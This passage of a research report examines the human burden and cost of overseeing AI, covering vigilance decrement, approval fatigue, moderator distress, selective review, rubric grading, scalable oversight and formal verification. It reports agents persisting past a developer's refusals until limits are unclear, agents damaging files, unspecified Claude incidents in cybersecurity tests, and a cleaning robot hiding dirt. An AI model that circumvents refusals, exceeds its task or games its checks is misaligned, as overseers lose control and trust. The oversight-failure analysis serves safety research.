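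A parent would still have to prove that the product was defective and the defect caused the harm, although a court may presume this in some technically complex cases. The preamble also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, so lawyers can argue over whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is a software defect or only bad information.

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have made it easier for people who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them to get evidence from its provider. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between a provider's fault and the harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

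Some members of the European Parliament want the EU to take up AI liability rules again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new rules in a debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Socialist member Brando Benifei also argued for a renewed European approach in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The interview discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

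For now, someone who loses money because a chatbot missed a clause in a contract has to rely on national law. Where that law requires proof of fault, the claimant may need one expert to show that the clause mattered and another to show what the company should have done differently.

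## What overseeing AI does to the overseer

Kretschmer and colleagues' fourth premise is that overseeing AI is dull and probably bad for mental health. Their only example of harm is content moderators, who may spend hours a day looking at violent or sexual posts. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's answers sees nothing like that, although the job may wear her out in other ways.

Overseers can face at least five burdens: the boredom and strain of watching for rare events, overload from supervising several AI systems, fatigue from approving repeated requests, distress from disturbing material, and blame for failures they couldn't prevent. Relieving one can make another worse. For example, a bored monitor who is given more systems to watch may become overloaded.

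### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like a clock hand, and had to report its occasional double jumps. They detected far fewer jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch, and their performance then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance, and its decline over time the vigilance decrement.

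Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research and describes three possible causes. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking. An employer could help a reluctant overseer by telling her to flag more cases and accept more false alarms, but this wouldn't help one who had stopped looking.

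In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the share of displays containing a target varied from 2% to 36%. Observers detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, though they also raised more false alarms. People who oversee a very accurate AI could therefore be more likely to miss its errors, which may appear in far fewer than 2% of its outputs.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) concluded from performance tests, brain measurements and people's own reports that vigilance tasks, though boring, take "hard mental work" and are stressful. People became less engaged and more distressed during these tasks, especially the difficult ones. Researchers had previously thought that the tasks took little effort and that people failed at them because they were understimulated.

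In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators spend most of their time watching, so they get little practice, but they still have to handle the most difficult situations. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

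Live monitoring of AI fits this description best. A nurse who watches overnight while software adjusts patients' insulin may have nothing to do for hours and then have to act within minutes. But a pharmacist who reviews 12 answers an hour always has something to read. Hemmerich and colleagues similarly distinguish driving on an empty highway, which requires vigilance, from driving through a city at rush hour, which requires more active attention.

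Mackworth's half hour is not a reliable limit on how long someone can review AI output. Many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and have a low workload, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far their results apply to an office. Research on AI oversight doesn't establish a reliable limit either, since Dhanorkar and colleagues find that most of it is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

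### Supervising several agents at once

An engineer who supervises AI agents can have the opposite problem. Suppose she runs five coding agents, and each stops every 12 minutes to ask her something, which makes 25 questions an hour. If she needs one minute to recall what the agent was doing and another to decide, the questions take up 50 minutes of every hour. A sixth agent would fill the hour, and with a seventh, questions would arrive faster than she could answer them.

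*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why keeping track of an agent is demanding. The overseer has to remember its goal, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. The information she needs is spread across logs, reasoning notes and messages between components, and it appears faster than she can read it. She is usually also a user, trying to get her own work done at the same time. Under this load, people tend to fall back on quick, habitual judgments.

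Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The slogan covers both fatigue and loss of skill, which an employer would have to treat differently. A tired engineer may recover overnight, but one who has lost skill through months of relying on AI needs practice. Some of the paper's evidence is indirect, including developers' accounts of their own work and a study of brain connectivity in people who were writing essays with a language model rather than overseeing one.

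*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in March 2026, reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Some described a buzzing feeling or mental fog. The table combines figures from Rogelberg (2026), *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, and HRD's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*.

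| Comparison | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| AI work that needed more oversight, compared with less | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| AI users with "brain fry", compared with those without | 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more frequent minor errors, 39% more frequent major errors |
| Share of AI users intending to leave their job | 34% with "brain fry", 25% without |

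These are correlations between people's own answers. Workers with too much to do may turn to more AI tools, so workload could explain both the tool use and the fatigue. Exhausted people may also remember more of their mistakes. The fatigue question named AI as the cause and covered any past occurrence, so a single episode was enough for a yes. Many respondents were probably checking drafts they had requested themselves, not working as appointed overseers. The survey also comes from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI and so has an interest in concluding that companies should redesign jobs around it.

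The differences between occupations are hard to interpret for the same reasons. HRD gives rates of 25.9% in marketing, 17.8% in engineering and software development, and 5.6% in legal and compliance. Legal and compliance workers may find checking AI less tiring, or they may have used it less.

Respondents reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools and much lower productivity when they used four or more. This fits the example of the engineer, whose extra agents cause little trouble until overseeing them fills her hour. But it doesn't show that three is a safe limit, because one agent that interrupts often can take more attention than five that rarely do.

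An overseer may also fail to notice that her checking has become inadequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They tested the code and looked at the results, but didn't make the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. If a manager asks overseers whether they are still coping, they may therefore say yes even when they are missing defects.

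### Approving requests without reading them

Approval fatigue occurs when a person starts approving requests without reading them because many earlier ones proved harmless. Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission 200 times a day, and each request takes 20 seconds to read, for a total of 67 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, she will see one about every 50 working days, after 56 hours of reading. By then, she will have seen thousands of harmless requests and will have reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

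Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an individual action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly every action were safe.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests.

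Fatigue may explain why the refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking through from earlier work, or not recognised the danger. Some may not have cared, because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Even if breaks completely restored testers' attention, the refusal rate would return only to about 17%.

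Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and a developer protecting a real database might be more careful. In the experiment, though, people refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the actions were approved automatically. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, including some of the same ones, the request didn't make the consequences clear. A request to run an installation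 script looks routine, but it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an alert user can't see without opening the script.

In one test, users who received fewer requests were less well protected, although fewer requests should help if fatigue is the main problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about, while others decided on requests as they came up. Those who wrote rules received fewer requests for actions that exceeded the agent's task, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133.

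Frequent approval can also mislead a developer who treats it as a sign of satisfaction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the developer trains the next version on those approvals, and the agent learns to write more such summaries. They don't show that this has happened.

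But people who approve more aren't necessarily paying less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users let agents act automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. Someone who lets an agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may well be a better overseer than someone who clicks through every request.

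### Disturbing material

Content moderators can suffer severe distress, but the amount varies greatly between workplaces. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa about their mental health. They found that 55% scored above 20 on CORE-10, a ten-question scale, which indicates moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. They compared these results with the general population and with Spence and DeMarco's survey of 160 moderators at a company serving the entertainment industry (*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*).

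| Group | Mean distress score |
|---|---|
| General population | 9.9 |
| Moderators at the company serving the entertainment industry | 10.7 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 21.1 |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | 25.9 |

The moderators at the entertainment company were, on average, barely more distressed than the general population. The groups may have seen very different material, and the African study recruited through online moderator groups, which may have attracted people who had suffered more. But such a large difference within one occupation makes it unlikely that reviewing content always does serious harm.

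Among the African moderators, those who saw harmful content more often were more distressed. Each step on a seven-step scale of frequency was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, so the gap between rare exposure and exposure several times a day was about 5.4 points. In interviews, moderators also described problems that would distress people in any job. Some feared the police because their employer had let their work permits expire. Confidentiality agreements kept them from talking about their work, and their pay was too low for them to afford outside therapy.

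*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether moderators' problems carry over to people who check AI. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see disturbing material. The two groups had similar ages, pay and working hours. Labelling data is closer than moderation to reviewing AI answers.

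Trained interviewers rated symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on a scale from 0 to 80. The 19 moderators averaged 4.9 and the 26 workers in the comparison group averaged 0.04, so the symptoms were largely confined to the moderators, only one of whom met the criteria for a diagnosis. Eight people in each group scored above the threshold for probable depression on a questionnaire, and hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group (38.5% against 10.5%). The study was small and had no measurements from before people took these jobs, so it can't show whether labelling or technical support contributed to these problems.

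Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The hours per day they spent on distressing material did not significantly predict how severe their PTSD or depression symptoms were, but a worse workplace culture was associated with more depression. The finding on hours partly conflicts with the African results, though the African study measured how often moderators saw such content, not how many hours they spent on it.

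The evidence on trauma therefore gives little reason to worry about a physician who checks diagnoses or an engineer who checks code. But the way companies organise moderation could still carry over. If a hospital hired physicians to approve chatbot answers under a strict quota, with constant monitoring and nobody to talk to, it would recreate some of the conditions that moderators complain about.

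Some people who work on AI do see the same kind of material as moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues report that Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence as part of safety work for ChatGPT. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who have to think up ways to get AI models to produce harmful content, then read and document the output. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports PTSD and substance dependency among data labellers and moderators, based on interviews with 113 workers in four countries. Such interviews show that the harm occurs, but not how common it is. A psychiatrist who reviews a chatbot's conversations with suicidal users could face some of the same risk, although her training may help her cope.

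### Responsibility without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An overseer in this position has to worry about mistakes she doesn't have the time to find or the power to stop.

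A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had a mild version of this experience. After the developer refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the developer could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. If the agent had then deleted something important, the record would have shown that a human was supervising it.

The AI Act is meant to prevent such arrangements. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that a human who is merely present doesn't satisfy it. But only the provider has a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the deployer controls some causes of that bias, such as motivation and the organisation of the work. A pharmacist could therefore have a warning on her screen not to rely too heavily on the chatbot while working under a quota that leaves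 her no time to check its answers.

There seems to be no study that measures how this kind of blame affects the people who oversee AI. The closest evidence is occupational-health research on other jobs, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, which links depression to unfair treatment and to the balance between a job's demands and the worker's control. Harm to AI overseers is therefore plausible, but its extent is still unknown. It is probably greatest for employees who work to someone else's quota, because they can't choose to check fewer answers more carefully, as a doctor who runs her own practice can.

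### Making oversight a tolerable job

AI can also take unpleasant work away. In the survey by Bedard and colleagues, workers reported less burnout when AI reduced the time they spent on routine tasks, according to The National CIO Review's *Brain Fry*. Burnout comes from chronic stress at work, whereas "brain fry" is more acute fatigue, so the same person could have less of one and more of the other. A doctor may be glad that software writes her notes and still find it exhausting to check a hundred chatbot answers. Her job improves overall only if the checking takes less time and energy than the software saves.

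Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people with training in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Participants felt better about their work when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or made sure borderline cases were graded fairly. Both approaches could also help them catch more errors per hour. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the AI's worst mistakes may be in the other tests.

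The researchers link these experiences to an established model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. For a pharmacist who oversees a chatbot, this could mean:

- dividing her day between checking answers and seeing her own patients
- finding out whether the errors she flagged were real
- being able to have a recurring fault corrected
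- discussing difficult cases with other overseers
- having a limit on the number of answers she must check in an hour.

These suggestions are sensible, but Faas and colleagues didn't test whether they reduce fatigue or help people find errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI, but they didn't test these on people who oversee agents either.

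Vigilance researchers have tested some of these ideas on simpler tasks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how well observers were doing could reduce or remove the decline in performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) reports that warning cues improved performance and made the task less draining.

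Each of these remedies has a possible equivalent in AI oversight. Software could cue overseers by marking suspicious answers, but an overseer who came to rely on the marks might overlook errors that the software missed. Feedback is harder, because a pharmacist may never learn that she approved a wrong dose. With planted errors, her employer could tell her straight away when she missed one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that measuring how overseers work is a form of surveillance, and that a company could later use the data to judge their performance. That would add to the strain the breaks are meant to relieve.

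There is weaker evidence that the remedies for moderators work. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, TaskUs, a moderation contractor, tracked 311 moderators in its own resilience training programme over 18 months. The study included only people who took the training, so it can't show how they would have fared without it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 60.6% of moderators said their employer's wellness service made them feel valued or heard, but many of the African moderators found such programmes inadequate. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure and a supportive team culture. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Global Safety Rules Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers* that a global union is pressing for minimum mental health protections for people who review graphic material used to train AI.

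Rotation also increases the number of experts needed. In the earlier illustration, each expert reviewed answers for six hours a day, and 139,000 experts had to be on duty. If each reviewed for three hours and spent the rest of the day with patients, 278,000 would be needed. The total time taken from patients would be the same, and the experts would keep practising their profession, but employers would have to recruit and train twice as many people. Breaks from live monitoring are more expensive if the monitor does no other work during them. A hospital that gives its night monitors half an hour off after every half hour of watching has to pay two people to cover one screen.

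## Ways to need fewer expert hours

Breaks and rotation make oversight easier to bear but require more experts. An organisation could reduce expert hours by sending experts only some of the outputs, having them write criteria for a model to apply, giving them AI help while they review, or replacing part of the review with a proof that a computer checks.

### Sending experts only some of the outputs

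In selective review, software scores outputs by how much is at stake and how likely they are to be wrong, and experts see only those above a threshold. To estimate the chance of error, the software can use the AI's own confidence score, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers differ.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. An expert needs five minutes to review each answer and catches 60% of the errors in the answers she reviews. The software marks 1,500 answers as uncertain, and 140 of these are wrong. Another 500 answers are not marked but concern subjects where errors are dangerous, such as children's doses, and 10 of these are wrong.

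| | Review everything | Uncertain answers only | Uncertain and dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Expert hours | 833 | 125 | 167 |
| Errors the expert sees | 200 | 140 | 150 |
| Errors she catches | 120 | 84 | 90 |
| Errors that reach users | 80 | 116 | 110 |

Reviewing only the uncertain answers takes 15% of the hours needed to review every answer and catches 70% as many errors. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because uncertain answers tend to be harder to review. At ten minutes each, they would take 250 hours.

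The other 60 errors are in answers the AI was confident about. Catching 36 of them would take another 708 hours, or nearly 20 hours per error. Skipping these answers entirely is risky, though, because a confident error can be systematic, such as a wrong syrup strength that the chatbot repeats every time, and no expert will see it unless the software also selects answers by subject. The company won't notice the problem from the expert's results either, because she still catches many errors in the answers she receives. The company therefore also needs a random sample of the confident answers. By the 3/*p* rule for sampling, a sample of about 425 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error and would take 35 hours to read.

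Passing the uncertain cases to a stronger AI saves more expert time, but may not help much with confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI grader. Combining the two in a cascade brought only small gains. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort.

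Selection can also fail before anyone looks at confidence, if the search for relevant cases misses some. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its model Claude during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent that searched for those transcripts had missed a set. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which experts couldn't have found by reading the first selection more carefully. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

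### Writing the criteria once

A rubric is a list of criteria, written by an expert, that other people or models can use to grade many outputs. For the question about paracetamol syrup, a pharmacist might write that a good answer asks about the child's weight, the strength of the parent's syrup, and other medicines with the same ingredient. A model then reads each chatbot's answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. Unlike a table of safe doses, a rubric can catch an omission if the expert thought to list it.

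OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers published in 2025, is the best-known example. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and other researchers can reuse the criteria without hiring the physicians again. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, made all 41,180 decisions about whether an overview met a criterion. A physician who took 30 seconds over each decision would have needed 343 hours.

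The saving is real only if the model grades roughly as a physician would. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, tested this with two groups of physicians. The first had 90 members, mostly residents, who are still in specialist training. The second had 45, nearly all attending physicians, who have finished that training. Both groups graded the same 11 models' answers to 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case, so each group made 82,500 decisions. The automated grader's agreement was 0.844 with the first group and 0.808 with the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

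That scale is macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's verdicts of that kind that the model also gives. Macro F1 is easy to misread as the share of decisions on which two graders agree. Suppose physicians consider 80% of criteria met and a grader marks every criterion as met. It agrees with them 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only about 0.44. Macro F1 is therefore useful for detecting graders that approve everything, which is the failure that matters most in oversight.

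On HealthBench the scores are lower. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against physicians' grades, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 with the same setup. But *MeditronFO* (2026) found that its grader, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with individual physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other on the same data (0.698 versus 0.672).

This doesn't mean that the model is more often right. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties. A model that learns the typical opinion will agree well with physicians in general, even when a physician with an unusual opinion has noticed something important. To find out who is right, somebody would have to bring in more physicians or follow up with the patients.

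Whenever the developer replaces the grader, experts also have to check the new one. *MeditronFO* found that its grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for particular conversations but stricter on HealthBench's 34 general ones. A hospital that switched graders could therefore see a chatbot's score change even though the chatbot had not.

The main limit on rubrics is that most criteria fit only one question. In the grading of AI Overviews, 35,028 of the 41,180 decisions used criteria a physician had written for that specific conversation. If writing such a list takes an hour and grading an answer by hand takes five minutes, the rubric saves time only after 12 answers to the same question. A developer who tests every new version on the same 5,000 conversations will pass that point quickly. To save time checking a single live answer, such as what its chatbot just told a parent,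 a company would need to use general criteria or have a model adapt them, and an expert should check the adaptation. Rubrics can therefore replace a much larger share of expert hours in testing than in reviewing live answers.

### AI help during the review

Scalable oversight means methods, mostly AI assistance, that let people supervise more or harder AI work in limited time. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. The owner could judge its work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but can't do that every time the robot practises. The robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, so it may learn to hide the dirt.

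The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central use of scalable oversight is to save human time, though researchers often discuss it as a way to supervise AI whose work no human could understand. People could understand almost any single action an AI system takes if they investigated it for long enough, but AI systems take too many actions for people to do this for all of them. A project therefore has to choose how much human time to spend per action, which limits how subtle a problem its overseers can find.

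For example, a team with 1,000 expert hours for 10,000 changes to a program can spend six minutes on each. Experts may be able to find a hidden security flaw in three hours, but that is 30 times longer than they have. If an AI assistant points to the suspicious lines, six minutes may be enough. According to the essay, some actions could still be so subtle that investigating one would cost more than the whole project, which would make it impossible in practice. The essay also distinguishes throughput, which is how many actions people can judge, from latency, which is how soon each judgment arrives. An assistant can improve one without the other. A team of reviewers that handles thousands of answers a day is still too slow for the parent if each answer spends a day in the queue.

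The essay reports no experiments, and other people's experiments have had mixed results. One much-studied method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims, including some about Covid-19. People who read a debate judged more accurately than people who heard from a single AI adviser, by up to about 10%. But a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong side is a weak comparison, because an organisation with a good AI could simply accept its answer.

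Recchia and colleagues made that comparison in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Their participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. None of the simple oversight methods they tested had an overall advantage. In the first of two studies, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the second, people could research the question online, and they became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that it had probably benefited from people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

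These results mainly measure accuracy, but the number of expert hours saved also depends on speed. In a debate, the overseer reads two arguments instead of one answer, so she could become more accurate but slower. It would be useful to measure how many minutes an expert needs to reach a given catch rate with and without help.

AI assistance looks more promising when it gives the expert something specific to confirm. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. If each took ten minutes to examine, an expert would confirm about five mistakes an hour without reading whole papers to find them.

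A high confirmation rate doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed. To measure that, researchers need papers with known errors. An employer can plant errors as sentinel tasks, but *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used natural ones, from mathematics papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, whose authors had later corrected a flawed result. The researchers checked candidates by hand until they had 100 papers in which they knew where the error was. An AI checker found more of these errors and raised fewer false alarms when the proofs were first rewritten in a form between ordinary prose and computer code. Building such a set takes expert time, but many developers can then test their checkers on it.

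AI review may already be changing what mathematicians publish. In a study described in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the research group MathArena had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. The researchers then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
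|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intent, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the earlier period and only two in the later one, so the fall is based on few papers. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 later papers would have had major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been only about 1%. The lower rates of minor errors and gaps also suggest a real change.

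Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which he recommends mathematicians do before posting a manuscript. If he is right, authors are removing errors before a referee spends time on them. But he also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI's argument, so it may be missing errors that are still there. The figures don't show which explanation is correct, but mathematicians could find out by refereeing a sample of the newer papers without AI.

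An expert can check a counterexample unusually quickly. If a paper claims that every number of some kind has a property, she only has to confirm that one such number lacks it, which may take minutes. Searching for counterexamples can't find every error, though, because a true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample.

### Letting a computer check the proof

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property on every input within stated limits. Until recently, experts had to write most of the proof. Category Labs, a blockchain company, proved that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It said in July 2025 that the work took four person-weeks. A year later, it estimated that AI agents could cut that to less than one, but nobody has repeated the work to test the estimate.

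Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which many other programs build on. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

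The work began with fuzz tests that volunteers and companies had already written for the libraries. These small programs feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers wrote a formal statement of what each test should show: for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements, and the small core of the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs. They covered 239 starting points in the libraries.

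OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. An expert reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 180,000 hours, or about 90 years of full-time work, so human review was not feasible. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

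The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only the starting points that had tests. It also concerns crashes, not correct answers, so a library that calculated children's doses could pass even if it returned ten times the correct amount for every child.

Experts still have to decide what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that even after a computer has accepted a proof, a person has to trust its definitions, the model of the machine, and the proof checker. Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about compiled code, so they didn't have to trust a compiler or model several programming languages, but someone still has to check the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles contrasts a proof with a bug report, which a person can confirm by running the program. A mistake in a definition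 can undermine a claim about all inputs without leaving any such evidence.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification firm Runtime Verification, describe the same shift in their own work in *The proof is in the spec*. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Some properties are also hard to state in a particular formal language, or in any. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a language for modelling software designs, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verifying a property requires having a property to verify. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's answer is clear to a worried parent.

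In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed that a successful verification can mean little. They reproduced another team's method for having a language model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a standard set of short coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, and only 1.9% had a statement that referred to the separate specification. The original method's instructions hadn't asked for such statements, so Vempaty and colleagues fault the use of acceptance as a measure rather than the method itself.

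Even a program tied to a specification can be wrong. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their system, every accepted program referred to its specification, yet 11.5% of them failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. A specification for the syrup calculator that only required a positive dose would allow almost any mistake.

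AI can draft specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a test set. This should save experts much of the writing, but somebody still had to judge whether each specification was valid. Where a 1.2% failure rate is too high, an expert has to read every specification.

Experts do the smallest share of the work when one specification covers many tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an AI translating proofs from Rocq into Lean. People defined once how to generate the statement that each translation had to satisfy, so their work didn't grow with the number of translations. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. Translation suits this approach unusually well because the original already determines what the result should mean. A new program for calculating doses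 has no original to match, so a pharmacist would have to help write its specification. Mathematicians similarly have to confirm the formal statements in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

### When AI checkers share blind spots

All four methods can involve one AI checking another, and the checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, warns that a GPT-based grader may give high marks to a wrong answer written by GPT because both models lack the knowledge to detect the error. Model graders also report flaws that aren't there, which wastes experts' time.

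Extra AI checkers help much less when they miss the same errors. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors. If three checkers miss errors independently, all three miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if half of each checker's misses are errors that no AI can detect, at least 10% of errors get past any number of checkers. Three checkers would then miss about 10.1%, more than 12 times the rate a company would expect if it assumed independence.

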